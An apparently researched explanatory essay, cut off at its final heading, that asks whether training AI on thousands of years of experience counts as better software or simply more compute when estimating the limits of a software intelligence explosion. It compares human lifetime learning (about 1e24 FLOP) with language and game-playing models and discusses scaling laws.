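# Training beyond a human lifetime in estimates of how far AI software can improve

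## Why forecasts of AI progress compare training with a human lifetime

Developers make AI systems more capable by using more computation for training or by finding methods that get more out of the same computation. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over the search for better methods, and have tried to forecast how far the methods could then improve. They often use human learning as a benchmark. A person can become an expert by about age thirty, and by the usual estimates the brain does much less computing in that time than a large AI training run does.

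An AI system, however, can learn from the equivalent of thousands of years of experience rather than thirty, and some forecasts include this among the ways AI could overtake human learning. This raises the question of whether a system that becomes more capable through such long training has more efficient software or has only used more compute.

### Compute, software and effective compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Because the totals are so large, researchers write 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

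Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought use "software" to mean every source of AI progress other than more compute. Their paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and techniques that improve a model's answers while it is in use. The inclusion of data matters a good deal here, because a better collection of training texts counts as better software even if the training code is unchanged. A larger collection is harder to classify, since a network needs more compute to process it.

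Training efficiency is the capability that a method gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers measure an improvement by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C divided by f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. If the old method needs 1e25 FLOP to reach a certain exam score and the new one needs 2.5e24, the efficiency multiplier is 4. A laboratory that uses the full 1e25 FLOP on the new method gets a model that would have required 4e25 FLOP with the old one. The model's effective compute, which is physical compute times the multiplier, is therefore 4e25 FLOP.

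Now suppose a rival laboratory keeps the old method and buys four times as many chips. Its effective compute is also 4e25 FLOP and its model is just as good, but its software has not improved. Training a network of fixed size for longer is similar, because it also uses more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) approximates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the amount of data. A network of fixed size that learns from a hundred times as much data therefore takes a hundred times as much compute to train. However, a developer can also train on more data with the same compute by using a smaller network.

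Efficiency multipliers need careful interpretation even in simpler cases, because their size depends on the baseline and the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The research group Epoch AI reads their results as a 6.3-fold advantage for the Transformer at 1e15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3e16. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at about 1e18 FLOP, so claims about larger runs are extrapolations. The same article estimates that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that one order of magnitude (OOM) of software progress might take about a year.

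### Why a forecast needs a ceiling

A software intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without needing more hardware. Each improvement produces better AI, which can then improve the software further. Davidson and Houlden simulate this loop from the day a company deploys ASARA, their term for AI that can fully automate AI research. As an example, they describe a system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They hold compute constant from that day on, so all further progress in the model comes from software.

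Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. In the model the time per doubling changes at each step by a factor of

2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p measures how much the pace of progress gains from extra researchers working in parallel. With the median values that Davidson and Houlden chose, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the factor is about 0.966, so every doubling takes some 3.4% less time than the last. (Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and at the lower values the loop fizzles out.)

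If r stayed at 1.2 forever, each software doubling would take 3.4% less time than the one before. The doubling times would form a geometric series with a finite sum, about 29 times the length of the first doubling. Software would have doubled infinitely many times by the end of that period, so a model with this property can hardly forecast the size of an intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling, which they call the effective limits of software, beyond which software cannot get more out of a fixed amount of compute. Such a limit must exist, because no program could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. They measure the distance to the limit by how much capability could still improve with the same training compute. They think the distance may be much smaller when measured by how far training compute could be cut without losing capability.

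In the simulation, r falls by an equal amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, so the ceiling's height affects the whole course of the explosion as well as where it ends. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. If the ceiling is twice as many doublings away, progress accelerates for twice as many doublings. The linear decline is a modelling choice, and Davidson and Houlden concede that it could be badly wrong in either direction.

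In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a ceiling more loosely, accepting that progress may stall well short of the absolute limit. Someone with no idea where it will stall might treat every doubling up to the limit as equally likely to be the last. The expected number of doublings is then about half the number needed to reach the limit. On that reasoning, the limit is worth estimating even if AI never gets near it.

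### Where the figure of 1e24 FLOP comes from

There is no theory of the effective limits of software, so forecasters use human learning as a reference point. It is a working example of a process that produces expert researchers, and they can at least try to estimate how much computation it takes.

The standard estimate goes back to Ajeya Cotra's work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time an intelligent person needs to go from infancy to peak productivity. If the brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second, then

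1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

Cotra used this number to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but she did not much trust it for that purpose. Even assuming it was the right starting point, she put her median estimate a thousand times higher. One of her objections was that AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had already used about 1e23 FLOP. If 1e24 FLOP were nearly enough for transformative AI, rich companies had been passing up an enormous profit. According to Epoch AI, she gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%. These are good reasons to doubt that AI developers could match human learning soon, but they don't rule out using human learning as an efficiency benchmark. Such a benchmark needs only an estimate of how much compute human learning takes, and the later forecasts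 are meant to measure how far AI falls short of it.

The figure of 1e15 FLOP per second is the weaker part of the calculation. It comes from Joseph Carlsmith's report to Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he spoke to more than 30 experts. The report relies mainly on an estimate of the computation needed to model the signals that pass between brain cells. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the arithmetic. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to one another. A neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of one signal takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the simple model leaves something out.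 This gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, with 1e15 in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain can do, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 1e21. Other methods give widely varying estimates. One starts from the retina, whose function is better understood, and scales up to the whole brain. Scaling up an old estimate of the retina's work by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives between 1e12 and 1e15 calculations per second for the brain, while scaling up recent neural-network models of retinal cells gives between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight, partly because the retina is unusually specialised tissue. He also says that he is not a neuroscientist and that the science is far from settled. His estimate of the computation needed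 for learning, as opposed to ordinary signalling, is among the less certain parts of his total, which is a problem when the total is used as a benchmark for learning.

Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is an amount of computing power that would probably be enough, given the right software, and the true minimum could be well below it. He compares his task to that of a builder who wants to know how many bricks a bridge needs and has one old bridge to look at. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but not the minimum. He finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than the arguments for higher ones. Over a lifetime, his main range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s puts the benchmark anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

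The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP also leaves out anything evolution contributed. Babies may be born with useful expectations, for example about faces or the structure of language. Cotra roughly estimates that all animal nervous systems since the first neurons have performed 1e41 FLOP of computation. Nobody proposes adding that total to the figure for one person's learning, but a comparison that starts at birth counts none of the computation behind what babies inherit. An AI system that has to learn the same things from its data uses training compute to do so, and that compute is counted.

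### From AI training to human learning, and on to the limits

A forecaster who uses learning over a human lifetime as a benchmark can estimate separately how far software could improve before AI training matches human learning, and how much further it could improve before reaching effective limits.

To estimate the first gap, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a developer trains ASARA with 1e28 FLOP, and that the finished system does as much useful research per unit of compute as a human expert. They put human learning at 1e24 FLOP, which makes AI training 4 OOMs less efficient. They call this a toy calculation, and widen it to between 2 and 6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty about both numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse do the same calculation for a hypothetical human-level model trained with 1e29 FLOP, using the then-unreleased GPT-6 as a stand-in, and get 5 OOMs. The size of the gap depends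 heavily on a guess about how much compute it will take to train the first human-level AI researcher. A higher guess makes AI training look less efficient compared with human learning, and so implies more room for software to improve.

Estimates of the gap beyond human learning are even more speculative, because the human brain is the only working example to copy. Davidson and Houlden list several ways in which human learning falls short of the best possible. People spend much of their time on things unrelated to their profession, and the material they study could be far better. The brain also has physical constraints that a computer program does not share, such as slow signals between distant regions. Davidson and Houlden assign each shortcoming a multiplier and combine them to estimate a gap of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, after lowering the top end because some gains may overlap. An experiment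 by Gundlach and colleagues gives some support to this concern about overlap. They combined several improvements to language-model training in one system and measured a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Longer training is one way AI software could improve beyond human learning. Davidson and Houlden argue that the brain is severely undertrained, meaning that it gets far less data than would make the best use of its computing power, because organisms do not live long enough to learn for thousands of years. They estimate the possible gain from longer training at 10-fold to 100,000-fold and count it as an improvement in software.

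If that is right, an AI developer could achieve the gain on chips it already owns, and a software intelligence explosion would have up to 5 more orders of magnitude of improvement available before reaching its limit. If longer training is only more compute, the gain requires new hardware, and a forecast that holds compute constant should exclude it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 5 orders of magnitude equal about five years of AI progress at that pace.

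## How much experience people and AI systems get

To compare a person's thirty years of learning with an AI system's thousands, a forecaster has to choose a unit and convert the text or games in a training run into human terms. The results vary enormously with the method. By three different counts, one recent language model got 100,000 human lifetimes of experience, about ten lifetimes, or less than a tenth of a lifetime.

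### Words and tokens

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. An adult who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 131 million words a year, or 175 million tokens. Reading 30 trillion tokens at that pace would take roughly 170,000 years.

Recent models do train on that much text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which is about 190,000 years of nonstop reading. Smaller models train on less. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and about 6.1 trillion for Olmo 7B, both 2025 models. The Olmo text would still take 35,000 years to read at the same rate.

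Real people take in words much more slowly. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour on average, which gives about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. (This matches 16 waking hours a day until the age of 18.) The tireless reader would finish that in 14 months. At the rate of an ordinary childhood, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would take about 3 million years, so the choice of reading speed alone changes the estimate by a factor of 16.

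Patel compares the 200 million tokens with the tens to hundreds of trillions used to train leading models and calls the gap close to a millionfold, which is the top of the range. For DeepSeek's model, the ratio is about 165,000.

Patel concludes that AI systems have far lower sample efficiency than people, meaning that they get much less capability out of a given amount of data. The token counts don't quite establish this, because some of the gap comes from models learning many things that no single person learns. The French company Mistral, for example, trained its Large 4 model on more than 160 languages, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). But Patel also points to single skills, where breadth can't explain the gap. An educated person can learn a new programming language without being taught by a hundred professors,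 while AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes.

Patel argues that the brain's size explains only a small part of the 165,000-fold gap. Larger networks do need less data to reach a given level, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. But Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, in which one part of a model's error shrinks as the network grows and another shrinks as the data grows. An infinitely large network would remove only the first part. Compared with a model that has the best balance of size and data, it would need about a tenth of the data. The formula describes current networks and may not apply to the brain, which Patel thinks follows a different one.

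### Years of play

The experience of game-playing systems can be counted in years more literally, because games run on a clock. The best-known examples date from 2019 and learned mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives.

OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, a video game between teams of five. OpenAI (2019) reported that it had played against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months, at an average of 250 years a day. At that rate, 45,000 years takes 180 days, which is the actual training time given in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), so the average leaves out idle days. The system beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

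A professional who had practised Dota 2 eight hours a day for ten years would have had a little over three years of continuous play. OpenAI Five had more than 10,000 times as much, and learned a cut-down version of the game with 17 of its 117 characters. OpenAI spent several weeks training it on up to 25 characters, but it was learning the extra ones too slowly to reach professional level before the match. The company said a next challenge for the field was to reduce the amount of experience such systems need.

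Even when experience is measured in game time, the number of years depends on who counts as a player. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted that an earlier version of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot played 180 years of games a day, or 900 years if each of the five characters on a team is counted separately.

The published figures for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for *StarCraft II*, are less clear. In the version that beat a leading professional 5–0, each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years during 14 days of training, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). A later version trained for 44 days and reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players. Fortune's *artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game starcraft 2* (2019) also gives 200 years for that version, which looks too low. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using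 multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that each agent in training had 16,000 matches running at once. At normal game speed, that comes to about 1,900 years of play over 44 days. A separate calculation, based on the number of game steps the system processed per second and adjusted because it used each step twice, gives about 1,100 years.

AlphaStar also learned from people before any reinforcement learning, by imitating the players in 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes a game, that is some 18 years of play, and imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. The thousand or more years of reinforcement learning that followed took it to the top 0.2%. A year of copying competent players evidently improved it much more than a year of trial and error, at least at the start, and a total in years does not show this difference.

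Self-driving cars are a more recent case. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier physical experience, Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, which would be 16,000 to 160,000 years of experience. Reinforcement learning for language models doesn't correspond to hours of experience in the same way, so attempts are a more natural unit than years. Patel says a model may make hundreds to thousands of attempts at one task, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

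### What counts as a data point

Measures of experience in years or words depend on how people happen to spend their time. Researchers who study how much data a network of a given size should have often use a more abstract unit, the data point, which is whatever the network takes in during one pass. A data point can be counted as either a single token or a sequence of tokens. If it is one token, DeepSeek's larger model had 33 trillion of them. But the network processes a whole sequence in a single pass, and DeepSeek started with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them during training. Counted in sequences, the same training comes to at most 8 billion data points.

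The unit used to count data doesn't affect the best way to split a compute budget between a larger network and more data, because the compute needed for each data point changes along with the number of data points. The unit matters a great deal when applying a ratio of data to parameters from language models to the brain, since the ratio depends on the unit and nobody knows what the brain's unit is.

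Under the simplest convention, a person gets one data point a second, or 1e9 in thirty years. That rate is at the upper end of Carlsmith's range for how often an average neuron fires. If the fastest neurons determine the rate instead, their maximum of 250 to 1,000 firings a second gives 2.5e11 to 1e12 data points. The largest estimates start from the senses, which by one common figure send the brain about 1e7 bits of information a second, or 1e16 bits over thirty years. Counting only the 50 or so bits a second thought to reach conscious awareness reduces the total to 5e10.

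Estimates of how much data the brain gets can therefore differ by seven orders of magnitude, and a forecaster's estimate of how undertrained the brain is depends directly on which number they pick.

However, the figure of 1e16 counts raw bits, so a fair comparison would count raw bits for AI systems too. DeepSeek's model chooses from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits and the whole training set about 6e14. A person therefore gets nearly twenty times as much data as the language model. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step of the game over roughly 1e13 steps, for a total of more than 1e17 numbers. That would make it far better informed than any person, which is absurd for a system that knew only one video game. Raw counts are misleading because most raw input repeats what came a moment before.

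Patel's count for a person rises from 200 million tokens to tens or hundreds of billions when sensory input is included. Patel argues that the extra billions can't be what makes people capable, because people who are blind or deaf from birth miss a large part of that input and are no less intelligent. This is a good argument against counting every bit equally. But a blind child still hears and touches things, so the argument doesn't show that the senses contribute little. It also gives no particular support to counting one data point a second.

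Sleep also complicates the count, because the brain appears to replay memories during sleep. Some people who have compared brains with language models think this replay runs many times faster than the original experience, while others doubt that it adds much to what the brain processes when awake. Replay should count as training, like a second pass through a textbook, but not as new data, because it adds no new information about the world. Similarly, AlphaStar learned from each stretch of play twice, but this does not double its years of play.

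Patel objects to counting evolution as part of a person's training, because the genome is too small to store the results. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime. The genome's size does rule out inheriting a copy of a trained network, but it doesn't settle how much training data a compact set of good settings could replace, which could be a lot.

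### Computation

A count of FLOP avoids the problem of defining a data point. Berner and colleagues measured OpenAI Five's training at 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 1e15 FLOP per second. The total is

770 × 1e15 × 86,400 ≈ 7e22 FLOP.

A language model's training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, so its main training run on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49e9 × 33e12 ≈ 1e25 FLOP. The table compares these totals with the usual estimate for human lifetime learning.

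| Learner | Years of experience | Data | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged thirty | 30 | 1e9 to 1e16, depending on the unit | 1e24 | 1 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 (play) | 1e13 game steps | 7e22 | 0.07 |
| Olmo 7B | 35,000 (reading) | 6.1e12 tokens | 2.6e23 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 190,000 (reading) | 3.3e13 tokens | 1e25 | 10 |

OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years, or 1,500 human lifetimes, but used only 7% of one lifetime's computation. Its network had only 159 million parameters, so it used little computation for each second of play. Dividing the total compute by 45,000 years gives about 5e10 FLOP per second, some 20,000 times less than the benchmark of 1e15 FLOP for a second of human life. The Olmo model similarly had a thousand times as many years of experience as a person and used a quarter of the compute.

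The last column is only as reliable as the human benchmark. Across Carlsmith's main range, DeepSeek's run equals between 0.1 and 1,000 human lifetimes.

### Experienced time and calendar time

These systems get through text far faster than a person can read it. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's model does, and Franzen reports that training it took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. Each day, a run that processed 30 trillion tokens in two months would get through about 2,800 years of reading.

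Developers achieve this by processing many streams of experience at once. OpenAI Five gathered 250 years of experience a day, some 90,000 times faster than a single player could. Berner and colleagues ran each game at about half normal speed, because that let them run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. About 180,000 streams must therefore have been running at any moment, and in 180 days no single stream could have covered more than 90 days of game time. Each game lasted about 45 minutes and the next started from nothing, so the 45,000 years consisted of some 500 million short games.

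Language models learn from text in a similar way. The training program takes a large batch of text, calculates how each part should change the network, and makes one combined change. The batches for DeepSeek's larger model grew to 94.4 million tokens, which is more than six months of non-stop reading. The program processes the whole batch with the same version of the network, so nothing in one document can help the network learn from another in that batch. A person who studied for six months, by contrast, would understand the last book partly because of what they learned from the first.

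With batches of that size, 33 trillion tokens allow about 350,000 updates in sequence, or somewhat more because the early batches were smaller. Each update builds on all the earlier ones, but the sequence is much shorter than 190,000 years suggests. If a person's brain changed only once a second, it would go through nearly 3,000 times as many changes in thirty years. An update averaged over 94 million tokens is much more reliable than a change based on one moment's experience, so the two are hardly equivalent. Still, the person may well have learned through a longer series of steps, each building on the last.

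A thousand years of experience gained in parallel should give similar results to a thousand consecutive years when the lessons are independent of each other, as they mostly are for facts, vocabulary and the openings of a game. The results should differ when each lesson depends on the one before. In research, for example, the result of one experiment determines which experiment is worth doing next, so a thousand first-year students who pooled their notes would not match one scholar with a thousand years of study.

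OpenAI Five gives some evidence that a longer sequence helps, though it is hard to interpret. The system lost its matches at an August 2018 tournament after training on about 10,000 years of play. OpenAI had already put most of the project's computing power into the system, so the team could add compute only by training for longer. A later version, trained on 45,000 years of play, won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one, though this figure is slightly inflated because the earlier version had learned an older edition of the game. The later version also had more consecutive updates and eight times as much compute, and the match results can't separate the effects of these from the effect of more play.

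Experience gained in sequence also takes calendar time, which adding chips cannot shorten. An AI system that thought at 30 times human speed, the figure in Davidson and Houlden's example, would need 33 years to gain a thousand years of experience this way. To gain that much within a year or two, a system would have to get most of it in parallel, unless it ran hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person.

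## When longer training is more compute and when it is better software

The cost of a thousand years of experience depends on the size of the network that has to process it. In the approximate formula for training compute,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network performs about two operations to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

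The formula also gives a sensible answer for the brain. If its synapses count as parameters, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and a person gets one data point a second, thirty years of learning take 6 × 1e14 × 1e9 = 6e23 FLOP, close to the usual estimate of 1e24. The match is only weak evidence for either number, since both start from the count of synapses. If a learner gets far more than thirty years of training, the compute required depends on what else the developer changes.

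### Training the same network for longer

Suppose a developer had a network that learned exactly as the brain does, and gave it 30,000 years of experience instead of 30. N stays the same and D rises by a factor of 1,000, so compute rises from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. On the same chips, a run that took a month would now take 83 years. The network would presumably know far more, but the efficiency multiplier is 1, because the developer used the same method with more compute.

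The answer is less clear if the developer had 1e27 FLOP available anyway. It could instead have trained a network 32 times larger than the brain for 32 times as long, or about 950 years. If the brain-sized network with 30,000 years of experience does better than that, the developer has used its compute well. Knowing how to do so is a form of software, but the thousandfold increase in the budget still counts as compute.

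### Moving the budget to a smaller network

Now suppose training compute stays at 1e24 FLOP, but the developer builds a network with a hundredth of the brain's parameters. The same compute can then process a hundred times as much data, which is 3,000 years' worth at one data point a second. If the smaller network ends up more capable than the brain-sized network was after thirty years, software has improved, because training used no extra compute. If it ends up less capable, the multiplier is below 1 and the developer should have kept the larger network.

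AI companies made a change of this kind in 2022. Until then, the best-known guidance was a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger networks. Under its rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would build a network more than five times as large and train it on less than twice as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments then indicated that network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the 2020 result to the small networks tested, an incomplete count of parameters and an unsuitable setting for the start of training.

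Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules. For a budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, which is a network nearly nine times smaller trained on nearly nine times as much text. They calculate that the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient at this scale. Its training run is longer only in that it uses more text, since it takes no more chip time.

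### Learning more from the same data

A method with better sample efficiency shortens training. If a new method reaches the same result with half as many tokens and an equally large network, D halves, compute halves and the multiplier is 2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites work by Dorner (2021) reporting that the sample efficiency of the best reinforcement learning systems doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. Some of the gains came from reusing old experience and from learning to predict how the environment would respond. Both take extra computation for each new piece of experience, so the saving in compute may be smaller than the saving in data.

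Saying that the brain is undertrained is different from saying that people learn from very little data. The two language-model rules show the difference. To match the 50-billion-parameter network from the 2020 rule, a balanced network would need only 3.2 billion parameters and 27% of the compute, but it would need 180 billion tokens, more than four times as much data. The balanced network therefore has higher training efficiency but lower sample efficiency. The brain may resemble the larger network, learning a lot from each experience partly because it is so big. A developer who moved to a smaller network trained on thousands of years of data would give up some of that ability to use less compute.

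Patel estimates, though, that size explains only a small part of the gap in data between people and AI systems. *LLM catapult* lists the gap as an unsolved puzzle and adds that people may need less total compute as well. If so, the brain must have some advantage other than a better split between size and data, because AI developers already know how to choose a good split. Developers will not find that advantage by training for longer.

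Better data can have the same effect as a better method, and Ho and colleagues could not separate the two in their historical data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to separate them by combining training recipes and text collections from different years and training models with up to 1e19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han searched for the best network size for every combination, so neither figure includes any benefit from a better split of compute between network size and length of training. The models were tiny by current standards, and careful selection of data may matter less for large ones.

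### The argument over what to call it

The case for calling longer training software is that a developer can choose N and D freely. Davidson and Houlden point out that biology has less freedom. An animal that takes twice as long to grow up is more likely to die before it reproduces, and feeding a larger brain may have been less of a disadvantage. For a developer, doubling the network adds as much to the training bill as doubling the data. If the brain's split is a poor one, a developer can therefore choose a better one without buying more chips. Davidson and Houlden's measure of the distance to the limits also holds training compute fixed, so any improvement from a better split counts as software.

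Training on thousands of years of experience arguably counts as more compute, because each data point takes 6N FLOP for a network with N parameters and letting a training run continue requires no new idea. Total training compute stays the same only if the network shrinks in proportion to the added experience, and it is far from obvious that a network with a hundredth of the brain's parameters could hold what an expert researcher knows. If it couldn't, the developer would have to keep the large network and use more compute for every additional year. Producing the experience may also require further resources.

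These arguments are about different training runs, so a forecaster can mostly settle the dispute by saying what happens to the size of the network. A gain at a fixed compute budget counts as better software, however many years of experience the training includes, while a gain that requires training the same large network for a thousand times as long counts as more compute.

A more serious problem for the software view is that AI developers have already made this improvement. Counting one data point per second, the brain gets about one data point for every 100,000 synapses, while recent language models get many tokens per parameter. Balanced training might improve on the brain's split by several OOMs, but it offers no gain over current practice. A developer who shrank an already balanced network to train it on more data with the same compute would get a worse model.

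So a developer can get this gain only with a learning method as good as the brain's. In Davidson and Houlden's example, AI training is 4 OOMs less efficient than human learning, even though the AI system isn't limited to the brain's short training. A developer who closed that gap by copying the brain's method could then apply the method to a better-balanced network, if the rule for a good balance carried over. It makes sense to include this gain when estimating how far the limits lie beyond human learning, but not to treat it as a separate discovery for automated researchers to make.

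### How researchers counted the 2022 change

Researchers who measure AI progress have treated a better split between data and parameters as software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that algorithmic progress is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the improvement in capability that growth in compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity. A better split therefore counts as software by default. Gundlach and colleagues define a training algorithm as everything except compute, and they explicitly include the balance of data and parameters.

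Ho and colleagues measured how much compute the 2022 change in scaling laws saved. For a given budget, they worked out the best result possible under the 2020 law, and then how much compute would be needed to reach the same result under the Chinchilla law. The Chinchilla law reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, from 2019, and by a factor of 4 for models on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They did not extend the comparison to GPT-4 because its developers probably knew about the Chinchilla law.

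Ho and colleagues' better-known estimate comes from a separate analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size, its data and its publication date, and used the effect of the date to measure algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold. This figure probably includes little of the gain from the 2022 change in how size and data are balanced, because the formula already accounts for both and the date effect should not capture a better balance between them. Ho and colleagues still count that change as algorithmic progress.

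Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the same period by combining the gains from individual innovations. They reached 3,360-fold, made up of 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the new split and 2.6-fold from everything else they included. Because the total rests on extrapolation, changing the measured difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% moves it to anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The 3.7-fold figure comes from a scaling law and depends on the assumption that developers had been following the 2020 rule, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

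The benefit of rebalancing parameters and training tokens depends heavily on how unbalanced the original split was. Google trained PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP, and at that budget the formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of about 26-fold from switching away from the 2020 rule. But that rule, as they write it, would have called for 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens, while Google used 540 billion parameters and about 780 billion tokens. With Google's numbers, the same scaling law gives a gain of about 3.6-fold, close to the figure of 4 from Ho and colleagues. For the brain, both the original split and the best one are uncertain.

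In Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 work, still counts the new split as software but is more doubtful about what the historical estimates measure. The review's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years apart, should differ about a millionfold in efficiency, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho suggests that better data may account for much of the progress, and that a few innovations may have become more valuable as developers used more compute.

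### Gains that grow with compute

The 2022 change is one of the innovations whose value grew in this way. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues gives the Chinchilla rule an advantage over the 2020 rule of 1.2-fold at 1e20 FLOP, 3.4-fold at 1e22 and about 18-fold at 1e24. The advantage rises without any further invention because the old rule gets further from the best split as budgets grow.

An efficiency multiplier can therefore keep growing after software has stopped improving. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Longer training has the same problem, since its benefit is very different depending on whether the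 baseline is the brain or a balanced AI system.

Forecasts that hold compute constant need an estimate of the algorithmic gain available at that amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the gains with and without compute growth, using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With the historical growth in compute, algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, mostly from the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by training compute. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms but see little benefit until someone built more data centres.

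A better split is less vulnerable to this than many other improvements because it uses the budget the developer already has. But the gain still has to be calculated for a particular budget. Davidson and Houlden compare splits at the brain's 1e24 FLOP, while their hypothetical AI researcher takes 1e28 FLOP to train, and the benefit may differ between the two.

### What a smaller network saves in use

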